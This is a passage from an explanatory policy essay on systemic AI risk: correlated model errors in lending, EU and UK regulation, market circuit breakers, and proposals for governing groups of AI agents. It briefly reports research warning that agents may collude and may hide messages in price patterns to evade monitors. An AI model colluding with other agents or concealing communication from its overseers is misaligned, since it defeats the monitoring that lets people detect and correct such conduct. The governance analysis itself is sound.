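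Each developer must still assess its own model, but nobody has to check whether ten models make the same mistake. Lenders could also use a small credit model to decide most of a country's business loans, even if the model were far below the threshold. The Act has separate rules for uses such as assessing people's credit, but they also apply to one system at a time. The code of practice names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which gives a conscientious developer a reason to study how its model behaves alongside others. But a developer can't do this well without information from its competitors.

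The Digital Services Act comes closer to dealing with undirected influence. Large platforms must assess their actual and foreseeable effects on elections, public debate, health and basic rights, including effects that nobody intended. They must also consider how their recommendation systems contribute to these risks, and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks. Chatbots come under these rules only if they count as platforms or search engines.

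A duty to reduce harm is hard to enforce when nobody can measure the harm, though, and experiments on individual users may miss a change that affects a whole country. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading account verification, an inadequate advertising database and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These failings are much easier to prove than an effect on public opinion. Forcing platforms to release data may eventually make cases about public opinion possible.

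Britain's regime for critical suppliers lets regulators supervise non-bank companies that banks depend on. The Treasury had not designated any by January 2026, when Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the delay. EU authorities had named 19 suppliers under a similar law in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The committee also accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected this on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was already running simulations.

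Designation would address only part of the problem, because the British rules mainly cover failures and disruptions in a supplier's service. A model that runs normally but gives every bank the same bad advice would not count as a disruption. Even so, a regulator that already supervised the supplier could at least ask about the model's advice. At present, no one can require a supplier to answer such questions.

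### Stopping everyone at once

Governments can use circuit breakers without deciding who is to blame. In the United States, stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. If the index falls 20%, the market closes until the next day. Exchanges introduced the first version after the 1987 crash. A much shorter pause helped during the 2010 Flash Crash. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

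Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors, who all knew the limit, hurried to sell before prices reached it. The rule may therefore have caused the kind of simultaneous selling it was meant to stop, and the narrow gap between 5% and 7% probably made this worse.

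In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to simulate which features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

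A halt for AI agents alone would be harder to design than one for a whole market. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, so firms would need to label them, and some would have a reason not to label them. If agents were also doing much of the buying, stopping them could leave sellers with too few buyers. A circuit breaker also depends on a public measure that changes quickly, such as a share price, and public opinion has no such measure. Stopping all business lending for a week would cause the harm the halt was meant to prevent.

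### Proposals nobody has adopted yet

One proposal is to audit whole populations of models for shared mistakes, as Ross and colleagues recommend for finance. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, shows what this can add to ordinary tests by comparing commercial systems for recognising text, speech and images. All the systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. When one system improved, it mostly got better at cases that another system already handled correctly. Each supplier could therefore report real progress while the people whom every system failed saw little benefit.

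An audit of this kind would need a rule for what happens after a bad result. No single supplier is responsible for a correlation, and ordering all of them to differ might lead them to add pointless randomness just to pass the audit. It might be more practical to require users to take precautions when correlation is high. For example, a lender could be required to get a second opinion from a person before rejecting an applicant whom other lenders have already rejected.

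Another approach is to set rules for groups of AI agents while they work. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that agents that behave well separately can come to collude when they interact. They propose a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitoring, rewards and penalties would make obeying the rules each agent's best option, whatever goals it learned in training.

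The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how often the monitor catches one. If colluding earns an agent $100 and the monitor catches one case in five, the fine has to exceed $500, the amount at which the agent breaks even on average. If the monitor catches only one case in fifty, the fine has to exceed $5,000. Pierucci and colleagues also warn that agents could hide messages in harmless-looking output such as patterns of prices, which would lower the chance of detection.

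Penalties are better suited to collusion than to a wave of selling, because an agent that sells to protect its client has broken no rule. The platform could instead charge for the risk that each trade adds. For example, it might raise its fees for selling when many other agents are selling, much as some cities charge drivers more at rush hour. An agent would then have a reason to wait if its client could wait. Penalties and fees both require a platform or authority with enough control to monitor the agents and collect payment, and the economy as a whole has none.

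Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures against the slower danger that institutions will stop needing people. To limit AI's influence, governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax the income AI generates, using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important industries. To strengthen people's influence, the researchers suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and a requirement that AI output in areas such as law remain understandable to people. They also want better statistics, including the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend unsupervised.

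Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI sacrifice some of its benefits, and that the more benefits are lost, the stronger the incentive to evade the limits. A country that adopts them alone might also fall behind countries that don't, and the most powerful economies could then be the ones where people have the least influence. The researchers therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. The statistics are easier to justify, because collecting them costs little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small.

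### When variety is worth the cost

Many of these ideas would make AI systems more varied, which can mean using worse ones. Suppose the ten lenders in the earlier example, where each business applies to three, all use the model that wrongly rejects 5% of sound businesses. They could switch to ten different models that each wrongly reject 8%. If the new models' errors are unrelated, the results change as follows.

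| Arrangement | Wrong rejections per 100,000 applications from sound businesses | Sound businesses per 100,000 that all three lenders reject |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ten worse but independent models | 8,000 | 51 |

Individual lenders make more mistakes with the worse models, but almost every sound business gets a loan from some lender. The independent models could each wrongly reject up to about 37% of sound businesses before they left as many without credit as the shared model does. If the models instead read medical scans, and each patient had only one scan, the worse models would misread 8,000 scans instead of 5,000, and variety would not help. Variety is worth the extra errors when people get a second chance, or when many simultaneous errors do much more damage than the same number spread out over time. In practice, competing models share some of their errors,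 so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can lead to worse decisions overall even when it is more accurate than any alternative. Suppose two firms hire from the same group of applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm to hire must choose from the remaining applicants using a ranking with the same errors. With a separate assessment, even a less accurate one, it might find a good applicant whom the shared ranking placed too low. But each firm may do better by choosing the more accurate ranking, whatever the other does, so competition alone may not produce the better overall outcome.

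Firms can sometimes get variety without using worse models, for example by varying their protective rules, as in Kohli's simulation, or by updating a shared model on different days. A government that wants more variety should start with these easier changes before telling anyone which model to buy.

### Who controls the switch?

Undirected influence is dangerous partly because nobody can correct it, but if a government gives someone the power to correct it, that power could be abused. A market-wide switch for AI agents could be used to stop a crash, but a hacker or a vindictive official could also use it to start one. Breeden's speech raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into agents' goals. A central bank might use this to discourage herding, while a government short of money might use it to direct millions of portfolios to buy its bonds.

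Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem on a larger scale. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI companies, they no longer depend on employers but rely heavily on the state. A state that decides which AI-generated culture is acceptable would likewise gain great power over what its citizens believe. In each case, solving a problem in one institution makes people more dependent on the good behaviour of another.

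Circuit breakers avoid much of this danger because they leave officials little discretion. The trigger is public, it applies to everybody, and the halt ends automatically. The court hearing in Anthropic's draft offers a different protection by making officials justify themselves before they act. That is reasonable when blocking a product might ruin a company, but it would be far too slow for a sell-off that lasts an afternoon. How much proof the government needs should depend partly on how much damage a mistaken intervention would do and how easily someone could reverse it. A mistaken 15-minute trading halt would do little damage, so it should require little proof.

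Slow harms are harder to handle this way. No obvious trigger marks the moment when people have lost too much influence over the economy, and a 15-minute pause would achieve nothing. The government would need powers that last for years and give officials wide discretion, and such powers are the easiest to abuse. It could start by letting independent bodies inspect AI systems and publish what they find, but not change the systems. Inspectors could still leak secrets or be biased, but they couldn't steer a market or an election by altering a model. Legislators could then decide on stronger powers one at a time and set an expiry date for each.
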